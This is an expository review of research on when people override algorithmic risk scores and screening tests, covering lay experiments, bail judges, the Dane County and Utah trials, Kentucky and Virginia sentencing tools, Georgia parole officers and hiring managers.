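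As in Green and Chen's experiments, reviewers had the same facts as the algorithm. The result is good evidence that a reviewer with no extra information can't serve as what Sele and Chugunova call an "emergency brake", because the largest errors may look no different from the rest. A large error usually meant that the student had done much better or worse than anyone would expect from the profile. Since even a careful reviewer had little to notice, the result is poor evidence that people overlook glaring mistakes.

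### Errors that the evidence gives away

To test whether people notice mistakes they are able to detect, researchers have to plant errors that conflict with the evidence. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that did this. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that together pointed to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants could confirm the rating or change it to high, medium or low.

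Half the participants had to give their own verdict before seeing the AI's rating. The other half saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a verdict. Requiring a verdict first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure meant to make reviewers think for themselves.

In the case with the wrong rating, 66.2% of the people who gave a verdict before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. The people who had gone first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change their verdict, and only 43.2% ended up with the right answer. In the group that saw the rating first, 34.2% were right at that step, and the difference between the groups was not significant. At least 17 of the 74 people who went first therefore abandoned a correct verdict after seeing the wrong rating.

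Of the 150 participants across both groups, 25 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, 58 (39%) chose the right answer, and 67 settled on "medium". So 83% of participants overrode the AI, but more than half of those overrides didn't fix the error.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI ratings, and used only witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. People who hadn't seen the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average when the witnesses suggested innocence, and at 80 when they suggested guilt. For people who had seen it, the averages were 28 and 71. They still leaned the right way, but the wrong rating had shifted their estimates about ten points towards the AI's answer. Again, answering before seeing the AI's ratings made little difference to people's final answers. After seeing the ratings,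 31.3% of those who had answered first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

This seems to conflict with Green and Chen's finding that people did better when they predicted first. But Green and Chen averaged scores over all forecasts, most of which were worth following, while Agudo and colleagues looked separately at outputs that were plainly wrong. Predicting first may help people use a decent algorithm better without protecting them from its mistakes.

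### Training and real stakes

Online workers have no training and little to lose, and some of the experiments tested directly whether this matters.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues repeated their study with money at stake. When participants gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 pence for each wrong one, they were no more responsive to the program's advice. Their final accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 61.6% without the payments. Larger penalties for one kind of mistake changed which mistakes people made but didn't improve overall accuracy. The highest accuracy, 64.5%, came from a scheme that rewarded people for agreeing with the program and charged them 50 pence for each override that turned out wrong. Each payment group had only 20 people, so the researchers could easily have missed modest effects.

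Feedback on outcomes, the simplest form of training, also failed to help. In another part of the Broward County study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended, and followed the program no more than before. These groups were just as small. In Green and Chen's much larger 2019 experiment, feedback made people's predictions worse. Bail participants matched the algorithm's forecast 42.9% of the time before they saw the first outcome and 26.4% of the time on average afterwards, and many started predicting 0% or 100%. A defendant either gets into trouble or doesn't, so any forecast in between looks partly wrong afterwards, and participants seem to have concluded that they should make more extreme forecasts.

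Seeing the algorithm's forecasts improved people's own predictions more. Among people who made a prediction before seeing each forecast, unaided bail predictions averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the algorithm. In the loan task, the averages were 0.799 and 0.757. A proper course, with many past cases and their overall results, might help more than either method.

The effect of expertise is harder to test with lay people, and it could help or hurt. Green and Chen acknowledge that judges know more about predicting pretrial risk. But they cite research showing that experts are less willing to take advice, and a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict better than they could. Professionals might therefore override the tool more often, which could cancel out the benefit of their knowledge.

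Even so, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) suggests that the predictive performance of online workers could be a benchmark for experts. But a judge also has to weigh risk against a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise the possibility that risk scores make people pay more attention to risk at the expense of other goals. If so, people's decisions could get worse even as their predictions improve, and a measure of predictive accuracy wouldn't show it.

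The comparison with the algorithm alone is the easiest to repeat with professionals. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied in a mid-Atlantic city mostly did worse than the algorithm too. Researchers can also check whether professionals respond differently to the same score for black and white defendants.

The rate at which people override predictions is much less likely to carry over from experiments to practice. Participants in the Broward County experiment disagreed with the program in 23% of cases, and judges in Dane County departed from their recommendations at a similar rate. But Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners, only 3.2% of the time. Participants in Agudo and colleagues' study, working on a task modelled on that system, rejected most of the wrong ratings. These participants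 had clear evidence, no caseload and no superior who would ask them to justify a disagreement.

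## Do judges improve on risk assessments when they override them?

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, did much to make judges' overrides look harmful. It compared the people judges had released with those a machine-learning model would have released. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). It did substantially better than the judges, but its decisions were simulated. The researchers knew how the people judges released had later behaved, and had to estimate how the people judges detained would have behaved if the model had released them.

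The judges in this study hadn't seen the model's predictions, so even if the model predicts better than they do, the study can't show whether overriding it leads to worse decisions. A judge who sees a prediction might override it only when she knows something important that the model doesn't. To test this, researchers need a court where an algorithm already makes recommendations.

### Overrides by 62 judges

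The mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied has such a court. Judges there began receiving risk scores in the mid-2000s from a tool that the city developed and tested on local defendants. The tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime. It recommends detention only for people with the highest new-crime score, about 16% of cases. For everyone else it recommends release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

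Judges received a report with the scores, the recommendation and much information that the tool didn't use. One report concerned a homeless defendant accused of endangering the welfare of children. The tool recommended release with in-person check-ins. A pretrial services officer recommended a harsher decision, noting signs of mental illness, a threat to others and an earlier release on similar charges. Judges generally decided based on the report, before a video hearing that usually took less than five minutes.

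The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The tool's risk ratings had some predictive value. High-risk defendants whom judges released against the tool's recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to get into trouble than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it.

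Angelova and colleagues found that misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. They estimate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 offences a year. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Those two shares appear in both the 2023 working paper and the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. The other figures come from the working paper.

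Judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, but the defendants released by stricter judges did not have noticeably lower misconduct rates. Those rates should have been lower if the stricter judges were detaining the riskiest defendants.

### Worse than chance?

The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

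The finding depends on an estimate of how many defendants would have got into trouble if judges had released everybody. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released got into trouble. The estimate for all defendants is 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the people judges detained would have got into trouble, making them safer on average than the people released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and because judges detained so few people, a small error in it changes the 9% a lot. The true figure for detained people could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, and at the upper end they would have been somewhat riskier than the people released.

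(Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct *rate* on these estimates, but it would still raise the number of people who got into trouble, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.)

The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable. The average gap of 2.4 points is nearly five times its standard error, and it held up in the checks on hidden outcomes, types of misconduct and groups of defendants described earlier. With a different statistical correction for noise, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 92%. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model like the one from the New York study on the same facts that the city's tool, a fairly simple points system, used. On average, the model lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points more than the city's tool did, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

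Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges either. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and looked at the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half. When a judge's predicted misconduct rate, based on the earlier cases, was one percentage point worse relative to the algorithm, the actual rate in the later cases was on average 0.69 points worse.

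### What the better judges did differently

To study what made some judges better, the researchers divided them into two groups. The "high-skill" group contains every judge whose chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, according to their statistical model. Even a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would qualify, so the group is probably larger than the 10% who beat the algorithm. On average, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared.

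The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they were similar in experience, gender, race and political affiliation. A career in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that significantly predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers tested many characteristics and this result only just reached significance, so it's not a good basis for choosing judges.

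Both groups also weighed the facts the algorithm uses in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone, then estimating how much misconduct would have followed if judges had always acted as the model predicted. Following either model would have produced almost equally good results, slightly worse than the algorithm's. Judges in the better group did better than their model's predicted decisions would have, and those in the other group did worse.

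The difference between the groups must therefore come from something other than the facts the algorithm used, and it may be private information, meaning information the judges had and the algorithm lacked. Some of this information was in the reports. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or with aggravating factors noted in the report, though both did predict misconduct. But of the weaker group's 3.5 extra points of misconduct, the researchers could attribute only about one point to predictable use of everything they had coded from the reports. The rest is unexplained, and could come from private information that nobody recorded or from inconsistency.

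The researchers also compared the release conditions judges set, and surveyed 28 of them about what they consider when deciding whether to require money bail. The table shows, in percentage points, how the better group differed from the others. A difference is usually called statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
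| Required money bail | −9.9 | 5.0 |
| Ordered drug or alcohol conditions | +9.3 | 3.2 |
| Ordered mental health conditions | +1.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordered no contact with certain people, such as victims | +7.2 | 2.5 |
| Ordered supervision before trial | +12.8 | 5.8 |
| Survey: weight on facts the algorithm uses | +3.4 | 11.8 |
| Survey: weight on race, gender and similar facts | −19.0 | 9.8 |
| Survey: weight on mental health, drug use, finances and similar facts | +16.4 | 8.1 |

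The survey is consistent with the idea that good judges consider relevant facts the algorithm lacks. It is weak evidence, though, because it included only 28 judges and the differences are barely twice their standard errors.

The results on release conditions are stronger, but they have another possible explanation. If drug treatment or supervision works, people released by the better judges may have behaved well partly because of the conditions. These judges may have been better at making release safe, which the algorithm had little chance to do, and not necessarily better at predicting who was dangerous.

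Shocking cases also affect judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had heard the case of somebody arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Judges could learn almost nothing from the case about the next defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person. Even so, release rates over the judge's next four shifts fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, mostly because judges detained more people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Misconduct among the people they released did not noticeably fall, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

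The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rose by an insignificant 0.2 points. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a graph in which the weaker judges' release rate is down about 12 points by the second shift. On a rough calculation, the difference between the groups falls just short of significance, but the overall drop is clear. The judges had new information that felt relevant but wasn't, which makes this a good example of how overrides can go wrong.

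### The Dane County trial

The trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. Imai and colleagues describe it as the first randomised trial of risk scores with a real judge in the criminal justice system. Court staff gave the judge the scores only in even-numbered cases. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers followed defendants for two years. The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the enrolled cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their 2025 results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

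Seeing the recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. But the share of defendants who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the scores changed who had to post it more than how many people did.

If these changes had improved the judge's decisions, errors would have fallen. The next table extends the earlier calculation for missed court dates to the trial's other outcomes, using the interim counts that Imai and colleagues published. Each figure is the change, in percentage points of all cases, when the judge saw the scores.

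| Outcome | Wrong releases | Needless cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

None of these changes in total errors is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a more refined calculation, also found no significant effect on any of the three outcomes. Among cases where the tool recommended cash bail, they found no clear sign that the scores helped the judge identify people who could safely be released without it.

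Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated how the tool would have done by itself. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. It would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail without producing significantly fewer wrong releases. In the 2024 version of their study, they found that the tool would have made significantly more errors overall on violent crime than the judge deciding without it.

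For new crime of any kind, the judge was clearly better than the tool only if one needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better, even when a needless cash bail counted for only a hundredth as much as such a release.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for a rule for when the judge should follow the tool. The best one they found was to follow the tool only when its scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and it also flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would have improved results very little. In a separate test, they gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also too harsh, though this is weak evidence about current models.

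### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the two studies is that Angelova and colleagues use the algorithm to select which people to release and leave the number to the judge, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the tool's actual recommendations, including how strict they are. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends cash bail too often would do well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

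This seems to explain much of the Dane County result. If needless cash bail and wrong releases count equally, moving a group of people from release to cash bail reduces errors only if more than half of them would otherwise have offended. About 25% of defendants in the trial were arrested for a new crime and only 5% for a violent one. With violent crime so rare, almost any recommendation of cash bail will count as an error, and a tool that recommends it more often than the judge does will almost certainly make more errors. By the same standard, never requiring cash bail would have produced fewer errors than the judge did, unless more than half of the people who received it would have offended without it.

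So the trial is good evidence that the county's recommendations were too strict by this standard, and that overriding them towards leniency was often useful. Imai and colleagues similarly concluded in 2020 that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary detention. The trial is much weaker evidence that the judge was better than the tool at telling which defendants were riskier. The mid-Atlantic study is more informative on that narrower question, and it found that most judges were not better than the tool.

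How strict a tool looks also depends on the court. Each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning the Public Safety Assessment's scores into recommendations. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a sister trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The judges there were far harsher than the tool. When they saw its recommendation, they departed from it in about 52% of cases, nearly always by requiring cash bail or detention where the tool recommended release. When they didn't see it, their decisions differed from it in about 58% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points, much as in Dane County, but a Utah judge who followed it more often would have become more lenient.

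Utah judges who saw the tool's recommendation sometimes treated defendants more harshly than it advised. Within two years, 14.8% of those defendants were arrested for a new crime, compared with 11.8% of those whom both the judge and the tool wanted to release. The judges may therefore have had some ability to spot risk. But about 85% of the defendants they treated more harshly had no new arrest, and we can't tell from these figures how many of them would have been arrested without bail or jail.

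Judges in the three places also had different information. Dane County held live hearings, where lawyers sometimes told the judge more about the defendant. In the mid-Atlantic city, prosecutors were almost never present and public defenders said little. Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Overrides should be better where judges learn more, which could be one reason the Dane County judge compares well with the tool. The difference could also be due to chance. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, a trial in a single county may well study one of them, while a study of 62 judges mostly describes ordinary judges.

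Finally, the Dane County data could easily miss an effect as large as the one in the mid-Atlantic city. In that city, judges released 83% of defendants, so the 2.4-point gap among those released comes to about two extra wrong releases per 100 defendants. Because the number of releases is the same in both scenarios, there must also be about two extra needless detentions, making about four extra errors per 100. In Dane County, a simple calculation from the interim counts gives a margin of error of about seven points for how much showing the scores changes errors about missed court dates or new crime. The comparison between judge and tool is even less precise, because it must also allow for the unknown outcomes. With all the enrolled cases, the margin for showing the scores would shrink to between four and five points, which is still about the size of the mid-Atlantic effect.

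## Whom do judges' departures from recommendations help and harm?

Overrides can shift errors from one group to another even when the total number of errors stays the same. Starting in June 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. It recommended release without payment for defendants with low or moderate scores, and made no recommendation for those with high scores. Judges could therefore override a recommendation only by detaining the defendant or requiring payment for release.

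Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among people with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways". Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, which may also have contributed.

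In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac estimated that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, rather than 4, if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of the people whom judges newly excused from paying bail would presumably have paid and gone home anyway, so the law changed who had to pay much more than who stayed in jail.

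The gap between black and white defendants also widened in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, attribute this largely to regional differences in how much judges adopted the tool. If white defendants live mostly in counties where judges follow the recommendations, the statewide gap can grow even if each judge treats black and white defendants alike.

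But some judges apparently treated black and white defendants differently. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, also studied race in Kentucky's bail decisions and found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode the recommendation to release more often for black defendants than for white ones. Criminal Legal News, which credits the study to Stevenson, quotes her as saying that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for black ones. Judges could interpret the label differently because it covered every score from 6 to 13 and court staff told them only the label. Lay participants in Green and Chen's experiments showed a similar difference when they saw high forecasts.

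In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who often followed such recommendations with judges who seldom did. The frequent followers released more than three times as many defendants, and the people assigned to them reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. This suggests that overrides kept people in jail for little benefit. However, a judge who is already lenient will agree with a lenient tool without being influenced by it, so persuading the other judges to comply might not have the same effect.

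### Protection from blame

Before Kentucky's 2011 law, judges could already ask about a defendant's risk level. The law added a recommendation without changing how staff calculated the risk, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk information. The 2025 version of her paper covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. She compared changes for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now had a recommendation, with changes for high-risk defendants, who had none.

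Decisions not to require money rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases, and by about 40% near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Some of this rise could have come from information about risk rather than the recommendation, because the law also required court staff to mention the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the risk level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. She found that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she attributed a 30–40% rise in marginal cases to the recommendation itself.

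She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, even though judges hardly needed a tool to recognise them as low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the judge. In her model, a judge compares two expected costs and is lenient when

p × M < q × D

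Here p is the chance that a defendant released without payment gets into trouble, and M is the blame the judge would then face. q is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge demands money, and D is the burden on the judge of detaining someone. If M is 10, D is 2 and q is one half, the judge will release anyone whose risk is below 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the cutoff rises to 20% even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

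The results are hard to explain if judges treated recommendations only as information about risk, but they are weaker evidence that judges were trying to avoid blame. Judges may have complied because a law showed them what the legislature wanted, or to avoid giving a reason for an override (although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough). Stevenson's finding that the effect faded is also a problem for Albright's account, since a recommendation should have protected judges from blame about as well in 2016 as in 2011, unless later changes in the law weakened that protection.

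The recommendation to set no money bail covered 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases, and even after that share rose by 50%, they still overrode roughly half of the recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac found a more surprising sign in Virginia that risk tools protect judges from blame. In July 2001 the state introduced a risk tool for people convicted of sex offences. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, while a low score left the recommendation unchanged. People just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. But among everyone convicted of rape, the chance of incarceration fell by five percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter.

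The tool showed judges how offenders ranked but not how likely they were to reoffend, so judges probably didn't learn from it that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score served as a second opinion they could cite if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender made notorious by political attack ads in the 1980s.

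If judges fear blame, their overrides should change near elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so some defendants seem to have been detained because of their hearing date, with little gain in safety. However, a small gain could be hard to detect if only a few extra people were detained.

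### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced another tool statewide in July 2002, for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud if its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The legislature wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment such as probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter jail term.

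Judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases, though prosecutors share the responsibility because they negotiate many of the sentences. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, describe wide variation in how judges used the tool. Stevenson and Doleac quote one judge who compared it to consulting psychics. The tool's influence also declined, with judges diverting 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% later.

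The recommendations still had some effect, since defendants just above the cutoff were six percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it. But overall incarceration did not fall, because judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be stricter. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest.

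In the main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, and other measures showed no consistent change. Reoffending should have fallen if judges had used the scores to lock up the people most likely to reoffend. The journal version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more favourable study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which a recommendation raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for theft. Offenders were also less likely to return to jail when judges followed the recommendation. The first result is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's, since a tool can help the people it recommends for leniency while others receive longer sentences. The second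 is harder to interpret, because judges may have followed the recommendation mainly for people who were already less likely to reoffend.

The tool put young defendants at the greatest disadvantage. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells of incarceration added only nine. Judges partly offset this by being more lenient towards the young. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones, whether or not the tool recommended diversion. Judges were also more lenient towards women and the unemployed.

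By contrast, among defendants whom the tool did not recommend for diversion, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white ones with the same score and guideline sentence. To estimate the overall effect of overrides, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had always followed the recommendations. The table compares this simulation with the actual change in each group's chance of incarceration after the tool was introduced.

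| | Actual change | Simulated full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Under-23s, relative to older defendants | +4 points | +15 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white defendants | no clear change | +3.7 points |

The simulated result for race shrinks and loses statistical significance if people facing prison receive a short jail term instead of no jail. In the real data, sentences for black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tool. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often spared white defendants with high scores.

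### Is leniency to the young a mistake?

If the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, sparing young people with high scores does harm, because they are among the most likely to reoffend and incarceration seems to prevent some offences. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the cutoff, who received harsher sentences, were eight percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years.

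Sentencing has purposes besides reducing reoffending, however. Many people think that the young deserve less punishment because they are impulsive, easily influenced and likely to grow out of crime. American law often reflects this view. Every state has a separate system for juveniles, and some states have gentler rules for defendants up to 21 or even 25. A judge who gives a 20-year-old a lighter sentence than recommended may therefore still accept the tool's estimate of the risk.

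Following the recommendation can also harm defendants. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) discusses work by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin on how differently algorithms and judges weigh youth. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may not realise that the defendant was rated that way largely because of his age. She could then give him a longer sentence because he is young, which she would normally count in his favour.

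We can't be certain from sentencing records whether judges spare young people out of mercy or because they underestimate young people's risk. Stevenson and Doleac favour mercy, which fits with the leniency towards women and unemployed people. They also built their own risk score and found no sign that judges departed from the official tool when the two scores disagreed. This is evidence against the idea that judges were correcting the tool's predictions, although neither score includes the private information that a judge might use. A better test would be to ask judges for a prediction and a sentence separately.

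In sentencing, then, this leniency makes more sense as a policy choice with a drawback than as a failure to recognise good recommendations. The leniency is harder to defend in bail decisions where judges may consider only risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail young defendants in bail decisions too, and that earlier research therefore exaggerated judges' prediction errors. This reluctance can't explain most of the poor results in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where a large majority of judges did worse than the algorithm even within each age group.

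### Stricter supervision on parole

Parole officers' overrides affect how closely they supervise people released from prison. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Officers could choose another level. The analysis covered 8,352 people with scores next to a cutoff.

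| | Officer followed recommendation | Officer was stricter | Officer was more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parolees | 6,157 | 1,254 | 941 |
| Average earlier convictions for violence | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Average earlier drug arrests | 1.89 | 1.26 | 2.02 |
| Average earlier property arrests | 2.18 | 1.88 | 2.45 |
| Arrested again within three years | 62% | 55% | 63% |

After adjustment for people's records and circumstances, stricter overrides were associated with rearrest rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower, while lenient overrides were associated with no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers know whom to watch more closely and can relax supervision for others without increasing crime.

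The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the study mainly compares parolees whose recommendations officers overrode with those whose recommendations they followed, and the officers chose whom to override. The study relies on the random assignment of officers to parolees, which should give each officer a similar mix of people but doesn't ensure that these two groups are similar. Comparing the whole caseloads of strict and lenient officers, as the bail studies do, would avoid this problem.

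Assamidanov and Powell argue that the bias may make their estimate of the benefit of supervision too low, because officers were stricter with people who had violent records, and those people should have reoffended more. But the same people had fewer arrests for drugs and property crime, and may have been less likely to be rearrested for any offence. Officers may have worried more about how serious a new offence would be than about how likely it was. If so, some of these parolees would have stayed out of trouble without the extra supervision.

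Black people made up 65% of the parolees whom officers supervised more strictly than recommended, compared with 57% of those for whom officers followed the recommendation. The data include only black and white parolees.

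## Do hiring managers make good exceptions to screening tests?

In *The Hiring Revolution* (2026), an Analysis Group interview, the economist Mitchell Hoffman says that most organisations that use hiring algorithms still leave the final choice to managers. Managers, like parole officers, choose which recommendations to override, so the main field study compares managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few, rather than comparing individual hires.

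In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; journal version 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced the same kind of test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm turned their answers into a green, yellow or red score. Firms encouraged managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

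| | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Chance of being hired | 23% | 18% | 8% |
| Average stay of those who had left, in days | 122 | 110 | 92 |

Hoffman and his co-authors measured a hire's quality mainly by how long the person stayed. Turnover is expensive for these firms because workers spend their first weeks in paid training and half of those who leave do so within 99 days.

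The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had just started testing with others that hadn't yet. The data cover about 266,000 hires. With the test, new hires stayed just over 25% longer, allowing for people who were still in the job when the data ended. Among completed jobs alone, the gain was 14%. Managers with the test did better than managers without it, but this doesn't show whether their exceptions to its recommendations helped.

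### Counting exceptions

A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. Hoffman and colleagues count every such pair and divide by the largest number that the manager could have produced with the same applicants and vacancies:

exception rate = [yellow hires × unhired greens + red hires × (unhired greens + unhired yellows)] / maximum possible

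Suppose ten green, five yellow and five red people apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one red. The red hire was chosen over seven greens and five yellows, which makes 12 pairs. In the worst case, the manager would have hired four reds over all 15 green and yellow applicants, making 60 pairs. The exception rate is 12/60, or 20%. The actual rate averaged 22% and varied a good deal between managers.

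A high rate could be a good or a bad sign. In the researchers' model, a manager's satisfaction with a hire is

U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, and b is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. The manager's bias, k, is the weight placed on b, between 0 and 1. The manager can't observe a directly, but sees the test colour and forms an impression from the interview and résumé. Managers make more exceptions when their impressions are more accurate or when k is larger. Exceptions based on accurate impressions improve hiring, while exceptions based on b make it worse. If managers who make more exceptions end up with worse hires, bias or error must be part of the explanation.

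### Managers who made more exceptions

Managers who made more exceptions to the screening test ended up with worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with job tenures about 6% shorter, though that estimate is only just statistically significant. The researchers calculate that a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

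Testing also helped less where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened job tenures by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at a location where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

Some apparent exceptions may not be real, because the data include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only applicant pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely, and the result held.

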